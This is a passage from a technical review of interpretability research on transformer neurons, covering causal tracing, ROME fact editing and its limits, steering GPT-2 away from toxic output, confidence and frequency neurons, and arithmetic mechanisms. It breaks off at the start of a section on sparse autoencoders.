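3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one vector, at one position and layer, to its clean value. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

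The indirect effect of the restored vector is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{restored} - P_{corrupted}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.4, or half of what the noise removed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to make its prediction there.

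At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. These figures can't show which layer produced the effect, let alone which neuron, because in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, such as ten (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*).

A restored vector might also matter only because it passes the subject's name on to later layers. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at one layer but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect depends on later feed-forward layers. Holding the outputs fixed made little difference when higher layers were restored, presumably because the feed-forward layers had already added their information. Restoring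 the lowest layers still helped when the attention outputs were held fixed instead.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

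Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons mostly in the top layers, but their search could not have found neurons that act at the subject's position. The two methods may have detected different steps of the same process, which would explain why the BERT result seems to contradict this account.

### Writing a new fact into a feed-forward matrix

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't show that a particular set of weights holds a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a factual association by editing the matrix of value vectors in one layer.

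ROME treats this matrix as a linear associative memory, which maps each of many input patterns to a matching output. The input is the activations of all 6,400 neurons in the layer, and the output is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call this input a key and this output a value, but they are different from the key and value vectors of a neuron. In this account, a fact corresponds to a pattern of activations across the whole layer, so no single neuron has to represent it.

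Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. Let $a_*$ be the activation pattern at the last token of "Space Needle", and let $m_*$ be a layer output that would make the model predict "Paris". The new matrix *W′* has to turn $a_*$ into $m_*$ while changing the output for other patterns as little as possible. The least-squares solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(m_* - W a_*)\,(C^{-1}a_*)^\top}{a_*^\top C^{-1} a_*}$$

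The matrix *C* describes how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W′* by $a_*$ gives exactly $m_*$. For any other activation pattern *a*, the output moves in the same direction, but only by this fraction of the distance:

$$\frac{a_*^\top C^{-1} a}{a_*^\top C^{-1} a_*}$$

A layer with two neurons shows what *C* does. Suppose the Space Needle has the pattern (2, 1) and another building has the pattern (2, 0). If we ignore *C*, the fraction is 4/5, so the other building gets 80% of the change. But suppose the first neuron is active in nearly all text, so that *C* has entries of 100 for the first neuron, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is then 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, because the edit depends almost entirely on the second neuron, which distinguishes the Space Needle from other subjects.

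The edit is called "rank-one" because it moves every value vector in the layer along the same direction, by an amount that depends on the neuron.

To find $a_*$, the researchers average the activation patterns from about 50 short random texts that end with the subject. To find $m_*$, they use gradients to search for an output that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty in the search keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

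Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same test on paraphrases | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Training one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
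| Training one layer, with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method in the table that does well in all three columns. The knowledge-neuron edit, which Dai and colleagues developed for BERT, does little better than no edit. Simply training the layer teaches the model the new answer, but the model then also gives that answer for similar subjects.

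The edit about Curie also affected text that doesn't resemble the editing prompt. The model wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Fifteen volunteers compared texts produced after ROME edits with texts produced after training with limited changes. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

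The researchers tested edits at every combination of layer and token position. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Tracing had found the strongest effects close to this location, and the researchers took this as confirmation that these layers store facts.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The match between tracing and editing holds on average over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether it also holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. Researchers usually edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but many of the traces pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

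The researchers applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers. If *p* is the new answer's probability before the edit and *p′* is its probability afterwards, the score for the edit is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

If edits work best where a fact is stored, this score should rise with the tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

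This result calls for caution because nearly all the edits succeeded. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the high success rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they repeated the experiment with GPT-2 XL.

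They also tested whether tracing might be more useful for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The last of these closely resembles causal tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose the model adds "Seattle" to the stream in layers 16 to 20. An edit at layer 6 could still succeed by adding a strong enough signal for "Paris", and the search for $m_*$ optimises the layer's output to do this. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers can use an answer written at layer 6, but not that the original answer was stored there.

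This weakens the case for treating successful edits as confirmation of the tracing results, but it doesn't refute those results. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. They argue that tracing measures where the model's internal vectors carry a fact, and that this is a different question from where to intervene. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact also predicts that edits will succeed at many layers, but it doesn't explain why edits to GPT-J succeed as early as layer 1 and as late as layer 25.

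### The same search finds neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowledge neurons are a special store for facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to pairs of sentences that differ only in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the incorrect "Carl cures that horses". If the neurons are special to facts, the method should find nothing similar for grammar.

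In BERT-base, the search identified the same neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and for none paired with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 showed the reverse pattern for most singular pairs. Setting the layer 9 neuron to zero made most singular determiners more likely and plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used.

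The neuron's effect does not match the grammatical rule exactly. Removing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually describes a plural noun but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. The effect was weaker on words like "scattered" than on words that require a plural, so the neuron may still partly distinguish the two.

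Removing these neurons rarely changed which word BERT preferred. The probabilities shifted a lot, but accuracy on the grammar tests fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. The knowledge-neuron edit has the same weakness with facts. Niu and colleagues cite *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), which tested this edit on GPT-J and T5-XL and found success rates from 1.66% to 47.86%.

In GPT-2 small, the search found five neurons for singular verbs, all in the last two layers. Removing them made singular verbs less likely and left plural ones almost unchanged. But the results for determiners and nouns were less consistent than in BERT. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the attribution patterns were across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same four kinds of test, BERT scored 0.56 to 0.67 and GPT-2 scored 0.15 to 0.24.

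In BERT, the grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the knowledge neurons, and their attribution patterns were about as consistent. The method therefore doesn't isolate a mechanism specific to facts. It may find neurons that strongly affect the output word, whatever the reason for predicting it. These results are evidence against a special store for facts, but not against the original key-value account by Geva and colleagues, which covered text patterns of every kind.

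Niu and colleagues used causal tracing to study subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 XL. The effect of attention peaked at around layer 25, and feed-forward layers had their strongest effects later, in layers 30 to 35. Meng and colleagues had found the opposite order for facts. Niu and colleagues reproduced that order in their averages for facts, but they also found a weaker feed-forward effect near the output, and some individual facts didn't follow the order.

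### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Someone who knows that a dentist treats toothache also knows that a dentist treats tooth pain, and someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can name either one when given the other. The researchers tested whether facts edited into GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME also carry over to synonyms and reversed relations.

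To test symmetry, they used 937 statements about countries and capitals. In one test, they edited the model to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, gave it "Rome is the capital of", and checked whether "Canada" was a more likely continuation than "Italy". To test synonyms, they used 568 statements about people's fields of work. After changing Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model was more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher.

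In GPT-2 XL, over 96% of the edits worked on the original kind of prompt, but far fewer passed either of the new tests. Several examples show how narrow an edit can be. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it output that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still output that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. An edit that made the model write "The authors near the taxi drivers is" did not change the verb it used after "The pilots".

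Editing a fact also often fails to change other facts that follow from it. Niu and colleagues describe a test from *Editing Large Language Models* in which researchers edited a model to change a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, then asked which city he had studied in. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded in about 50% of such cases, compared with about 90% for paraphrases of the edited fact.

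Meng and colleagues' original paper answers the symmetry results well, since it warns that edits work in only one direction and that the reverse statement needs a second edit. This follows from the ROME formula, which applies the edit to the activation pattern for "Canada" and affects "Rome" only to the extent that its pattern is similar. We would expect a model that stores facts by subject, with a separate entry for each direction, to fail the symmetry test.

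The test is also stricter than it may seem, because the edit didn't specify that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy. "Italy" is therefore still a reasonable answer after the edit, and it is wrong only if a city can't be the capital of two countries.

The synonym test has a different problem. Niu and colleagues describe asking for the person's occupation after "Anaxagoras is a", but ROME's search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after exactly these words. The penalty therefore discourages the result that the test required. This could explain some of the failures, and testing with a differently worded occupation prompt would show how many.

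The toothache example is harder to explain away. Meng and colleagues' paraphrases change only the wording around a subject, whereas Niu and colleagues changed the subject's name. If the middle layers recognised the meaning of "toothache", the activation pattern for "tooth pain" should be similar enough for the edit to carry over, but in this case the edit didn't.

However, even a narrow edit does not show how the model stored the original fact. The training data may state the same fact in many wordings and in both directions, and the model could learn a separate association for each. An edit that changes one of them would leave the others in place. Such a model could answer most questions about Canada's capital correctly without storing the fact in a single place. Whether to call these associations "knowledge" is partly a question of definition, but the experiments do show that ROME changes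 too few of them for the model to behave as if it had learned a new fact.

### Attention and alternative neurons

Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues edited only feed-forward weights, but attention weights may also store facts. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared feed-forward and attention layers in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, using questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

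They measured a neuron's importance by how much its output *v* raises the log probability of the correct word *w* when added to the stream *x* at that layer:

$$\log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

The probabilities come from vocabulary projection. Unlike a neuron's word list alone, this measure reflects what the residual stream already contains. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 large cut the average probability of the correct answer from 7.1% to 3.4%. Zeroing the ten neurons with the largest activations instead raised it to 8.6%, perhaps because many of those neurons supported competing words.

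An attention head's output is also a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so Yu and Ananiadou divided it into "attention neurons" and scored these in the same way. They concluded that attention layers also store knowledge, and that related kinds of knowledge, such as languages and countries, tend to be stored in the same heads. For example, a head that moves information from "France" to the end of a prompt could also convert it into "French".

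They also traced what activates the important neurons. Deep feed-forward neurons get most of their input from attention neurons in medium-to-deep layers, which depend on feed-forward neurons in shallow and medium layers. This sequence could reconcile the earlier findings, since the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified would come near its start and top-layer neurons like those in BERT would come at its end. However, the importance score counts only direct effects on the output, so it is likely to favour deep layers.

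In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that different sets of neurons can store the same fact. This resembles the redundancy among Llama's neurons for words after "an". A knowledge-neuron edit may therefore fail even when it changes the right neurons, because others still supply the old answer.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes two competing hypotheses: that facts are stored in feed-forward layers, and that they are stored in attention. It also covers research on "knowledge circuits", the connections between components that a fact depends on. In a 2023 experiment cited in the survey, researchers blocked feed-forward or attention layers and measured the effect on factual recall. They found that early feed-forward layers mainly added information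 about the subject, and upper attention layers mainly extracted the requested property. This is close to the sequence that Meng and colleagues proposed.

According to Jia and colleagues, Qiu and others found in 2024 that changing key vectors is generally more effective than changing value vectors. Both the knowledge-neuron edit and ROME change only value vectors. Changing a key vector alters which contexts activate a neuron, so it could affect a fact without changing what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

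Some researchers now use ROME without tracing the fact first. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied it at the default layer set by a standard software package. Hase and colleagues' results support skipping the trace, because they show that the choice of layer matters much more than the trace for an individual fact.

Edits can also leave a recognisable mark in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how researchers may be able to identify the layer changed by a ROME edit from the edit's rank-one form, and the relation it concerned from the edited matrix. If training stored each fact as one large rank-one change, an edit would presumably be hard to distinguish from thousands of similar changes. The mark therefore suggests that ROME stores facts differently than training does.

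## Explaining and changing model behaviour through neurons

Steering sets chosen activations to new values while a model runs, without changing its weights as fact editing does. Researchers have used steering and ablation to study how neurons affect the tone of a text, the model's confidence, and simple arithmetic. None of these amounts to completing a stored phrase, so the results show how far the key-value account extends. That account already fails to explain positional neurons.

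### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

In 2022, Geva and colleagues reasoned that if feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, promoting harmless words should make GPT-2 less offensive. In less than five minutes, they searched the lists of words promoted by value vectors in the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten vectors with coherent lists. One promotes "thank" and "apologies", and another promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". The researchers then fixed the ten activations at 3, a relatively high value, for every input.

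The researchers compared this with three other methods. The first also steered ten neurons, but chose them with the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The researchers scored the top 30 words of each value vector as one text, then randomly picked ten vectors with very low scores. The second, self-debiasing, adds a prompt that encourages toxic text, checks which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the normal output. The third bans a list of words.

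GPT-2 generated 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts known to produce extremely toxic text. A continuation counted as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen by score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banned words | 46.9% | not reported |

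Steering the hand-picked neurons cut toxicity by 47%, more than any other method, but it also reduced fluency the most. Perplexity rose, which means the model gave the correct next token about 14% less probability on average.

The neurons chosen by score are a useful control because they show that forcing ten harmless value vectors into the stream is not enough, and that the words those vectors promote matter. But the control also disturbed the model less, as its lower perplexity shows, so the strength of the intervention could explain some of the gap. The evaluation was automatic and would count a continuation that drifts into irrelevant thanks as a success.

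The experiment supports the claim that value vectors promote groups of words. It doesn't test the claim about keys, because fixing an activation bypasses the key vector. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses these neurons to keep its output polite.

### Predicting when a model can stop

Activations can also indicate whether a model has finished making its prediction. In the WikiText-103 model, the token that is finally predicted often becomes the top-ranked token several layers before the end and stays there. Geva and colleagues used this to build an early-exit rule, which skips the remaining layers once the prediction seems settled.

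To create a rule for stopping the model early, the researchers grouped similar value vectors into clusters and ran 10,000 texts through the model, using 9,000 to build the rule and the rest to test it. At each layer, they recorded which clusters the ten largest contributions came from and whether the prediction settled there. For a new text, the rule compares the active clusters with these records. It stops the model at a layer if the active clusters overlap more with those of texts whose prediction settled there than with those of texts that needed later layers.

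The early answer matched the model's final prediction 94.1% of the time, and the rule skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20%. A perfect rule would skip about six layers, based on how often predictions settled at each layer. Classifiers that used the whole residual stream did about as well as the cluster rule. They were 94.4% accurate and skipped 18.8% of layers. GPT-2 has less scope for skipping layers, since 34% of its predictions settled only in the last of its 24 layers, compared with 15% in the last layer of the WikiText-103 model.

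These savings are measured in layers rather than running time. A working system would also need to replace the vectors that the skipped layers would have produced, because attention at later positions normally uses them.

This evidence is correlational, because the rule is based only on which neurons contribute most. It is compatible with the memory account but doesn't favour it over other explanations. A cluster could be a good sign that the prediction has settled without causing it to settle.

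### Neurons that regulate confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found that an entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium makes predictions less certain by shrinking every word's score. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained how such neurons avoid favouring particular words.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. The model's matrix of output word vectors can be broken down into 768 perpendicular directions, about a dozen of which have almost no effect on the next-word scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dozen directions, so they change the scores mainly by making the stream vector longer before the final normalisation step.

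Suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0), where the first coordinate gives the score for "York", the second the score for "Delhi", and the third affects no word. If normalisation scales every vector to a length of 10, the scores become 8 and 6, and "York" has a probability of 0.88. If an entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third coordinate, the vector becomes (4, 3, 12), which is 2.6 times as long, so the scores after normalisation are only about 3.1 and 2.3. "York" still ranks first, but its probability falls to 0.68.

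To test this explanation, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation divisor at its original value. If *T* is the average size of the change in the first test and *D* is the average size in the second, the share of the effect that depends on normalisation is

$$1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

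For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, *D* and *T* did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, *D* was much smaller than *T*, sometimes a small fraction of it. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging. But anything that lowers the model's confidence, even at random, would have this pattern. Repeated text provides better evidence that the neuron has a specific role.

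In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 small the same sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict the token that came next, which makes the model very confident. Neuron 2378 becomes more active during the repetition. Capping its activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Switching off the strongest induction head made the neuron much less active. The neuron therefore counteracts some of the confidence that repetition produces.

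The neuron's key fits the memory account because repetition is a pattern in the text, but its value vector doesn't fit because it doesn't represent any continuation.

### Neurons that track word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's score according to how common the word is. If a neuron adds *c* times the logarithm of each word's frequency *f*(*w*) to the scores, the new probabilities are

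$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\, f(w)^c$$

Setting *c* = 0.1 roughly triples a word's odds relative to a word that is 50,000 times less common. A negative *c* favours rare words.

The researchers looked for these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, because its training text is public and they could count the words. They ablated each neuron and then restored the scores along the word-frequency direction only. If most of the neuron's effect on the loss disappeared, the neuron worked through that direction. The five neurons they examined most closely all met this test. Because the researchers had used the same test to select them, the result shows that such neurons exist but not that they are common. They also found some in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

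Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M makes common words less likely and rare ones more likely, yet its activation brings the model's prediction closer to the true word frequencies. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur, and that the neuron corrects for this.

Token-frequency neurons fit the memory account poorly because their value vectors rank words by how common they are overall, rather than by how likely they are to follow a particular context. A person reading the top of the ranking would probably see unrelated rare words and conclude that the neuron has no coherent function.

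### Choosing a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023) tested this on 10,000 similar prompts. They subtracted the total probability of invalid end years from that of valid ones. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, where 100% would mean it put all its probability on later years.

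To find the parts responsible, the researchers used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged. They took the replacements from the same prompts with the start year changed to end in "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes.

A few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) then do most of the remaining computation. Layers 9 and 10 make the years after the start year more likely, and layer 11 mainly does this for the first 50 of them. Layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later layers. When only these parts and their connections received the true start year, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its score. When everything except these parts received it, the score fell to −36.6%,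 so invalid years became more likely than valid ones.

The researchers then patched each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons separately and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can make the comparison, because its value vector ranks the end years in the same order for every prompt, while the correct order depends on the start year. But the ten most important neurons together roughly reproduce the comparison.

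As a simplified example, suppose four neurons lower the scores of all end years up to 20, 40, 60 and 80 respectively, and each becomes active when the start year is at or above its limit. A start year of 47 activates the first two, which lower the scores of years up to 40. The scores of years 41 to 47 should also be lowered but aren't, and more neurons with other limits would close this gap. The real neurons have less tidy patterns, but Hanna and colleagues found that adding more of them sharpened the boundary too.

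Each neuron in this example fits the memory account, with a range of start years as its key and a set of end years as its value. The comparison appears only when the neurons' outputs are added together. Hanna and colleagues point out that the mechanism could still be a lookup table of which years are later than which.

The mechanism also handles prices, as in "ranges from $1732 to $17", which suggests that it isn't pure memorisation. But other examples suggest that GPT-2 lacks real knowledge of numbers. It also uses the mechanism for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicts a later year. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it doesn't use the mechanism and repeats "32" instead. Hanna and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's ability lies somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

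### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Larger models can do exact arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers when the researchers fixed the other neurons in those layers at their average activations.

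The researchers explicitly interpret these neurons as key-value memories. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the output scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number or a result with a certain remainder after division. The researchers call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

Several vague rules can together determine an exact answer. A result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 158. Each rule adds a little to the score of every number that fits it, so 158 gets the highest total.

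The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules by comparing the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each rule should cover. They accepted any overlap above 60%, so many labels are only approximate. Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Accuracy on a prompt fell much more when they removed neurons from several rules that apply to it than when they removed the same number from rules that don't.

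Nikankin and colleagues found that more rule neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. They had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied.

The memory account describes most of these neurons well if a "pattern" can be a property of numbers rather than a sequence of words. But the neurons seem to be separate from any store of facts. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) compares the 400 most important units for different tasks in GPT-J. These units appear to be drawn from the 4,096 coordinates of a layer's output rather than from its neurons. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of them, while arithmetic and factual questions shared 9% to 10%, about what would be expected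 by chance.

### Adding six to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition even for calendar questions. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

The researchers searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then copied that part of the stream from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In month questions, this worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from a month question into an addition never produced a month, and it produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high.

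The model often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, but copying from failed questions like this one produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The error in those cases must come from turning the sum into a month.

The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that contribute to the sum for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups whose activations repeat as the sum increases, for instance every 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that repeats every 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. Shilov and colleagues later used these 28 neurons to check the attribution method they used to search for neuron communities.

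This account overlaps with the bag of heuristics, since "the result ends in 4" could describe the same neuron. The two accounts differ on how organised the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues see the repeating features as one part of a looser collection of rules, while Feucht and colleagues describe a single addition mechanism shared by several tasks. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that the rules may be pieces of a procedure that handles units, tens and hundreds separately, although they call their neuron results preliminary.

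The calendar result is hard to explain with a simple memory account. Llama computes an intermediate number that appears in neither the question nor the answer, even though a model could easily memorise the answers for all 144 combinations of a starting month and an offset of one to 12 months. The answer is therefore not a stored continuation of the question, although individual neurons may still pair a numerical pattern with an output.

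### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Models sometimes solve a sum written in symbols but fail when the same sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python, or the reverse. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models use different neurons for each format.

The researchers ranked neurons by attribution, checked the top ones by patching, and kept those that were important in all three formats. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, they ablated the other late feed-forward neurons but left attention and the earlier layers intact. Roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly normal performance. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect.

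The neurons' roles varied more across formats than their importance did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped.

The researchers then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in the same neurons, not from the use of different neurons.

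However, the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the answer, and these neurons help write that answer to the residual stream. Copying them could therefore correct a failure regardless of its cause, much as a ROME edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the original fact. For instance, if the model had misread a number in the word problem, the copied activations would still produce the right answer. Copying only what attention brings to the last position would show whether the failure begins before these neurons.

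## Single neurons compared with learned features

A neuron's activation shows what a layer has recognised only if few patterns activate that neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated patterns. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so we can't tell from its activation alone which of these is present. Liu and colleagues still described polysemanticity as a fundamental problem in 2026.

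Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and instead trained separate networks to rewrite activations as "features", each meant to have a single meaning. Since 2025, several groups have compared these features with ordinary neurons, and the neurons have done better than most researchers expected.

### Three word pairs on two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might have to recognise three word pairs.

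| Text ends with | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 0 |
| civil war | 0 | 1 |
| high school | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active on both "social security" and "high school", so its activation leaves two possibilities. The two activations together identify the pair.

The layer can also complete all three phrases by combining the two neurons, as in the earlier "Jersey" example. If neuron 1 gives "number" a score of 3, "students" 2 and "veterans" 0, and neuron 2 gives "veterans" 3, "students" 2 and "number" 0, the top word is "number" after "social security", "veterans" after "civil war" and "students" after "high school".

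This arrangement fails if two of the features can occur at once. "Social security" and "civil war" together would give the pattern (1, 1), which represents "high school". Two different word pairs can't end at the same token, so they avoid this problem. Short word sequences are therefore good candidates for superposition, and better ones than topics, since a text can be about both law and football.

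However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people often treat the two as the same thing. If we delete the "civil war" row from the table, two neurons represent two features, but neuron 1 is still active on both remaining pairs. A model can mix features across neurons even when it has enough neurons to separate them.

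### Compound words in Pythia

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. A feature that the classifier can detect from one neuron may have a neuron dedicated to it, while information about a feature that requires several neurons is spread across them.

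In the two-neuron example, a classifier for "high school" that uses only neuron 1 would wrongly accept every instance of "social security". A classifier that uses both neurons makes no mistakes if it tests whether their activations add up to more than 1.5. A classifier for "social security" would test whether neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's is above 0.5.

For compound words such as "social security", the researchers compared texts containing the full phrase with texts containing only one of its words, so a neuron that merely detects "security" would fail the test. In the early layers, they found no single neuron that reliably identified "social security", because the best candidates were also active on many unrelated word pairs. But a small group of these neurons together identified the phrase almost perfectly.

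The middle layers, by contrast, had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of a text, such as whether it is in French. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. The study covered over 100 features in ten categories.

A successful probe shows that the neurons carry the information, but the model may not use it in the same way, or at all. Still, the compound-word result is a serious problem for any search that examines neurons one at a time, because a neuron's trigger examples would look like a jumble of phrases even if the layer as a whole recognised "social security".

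### Autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, one can try to recover them by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* from the model, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The entries of *f* are the activations of the learned features, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild *x* from them. Training typically minimises

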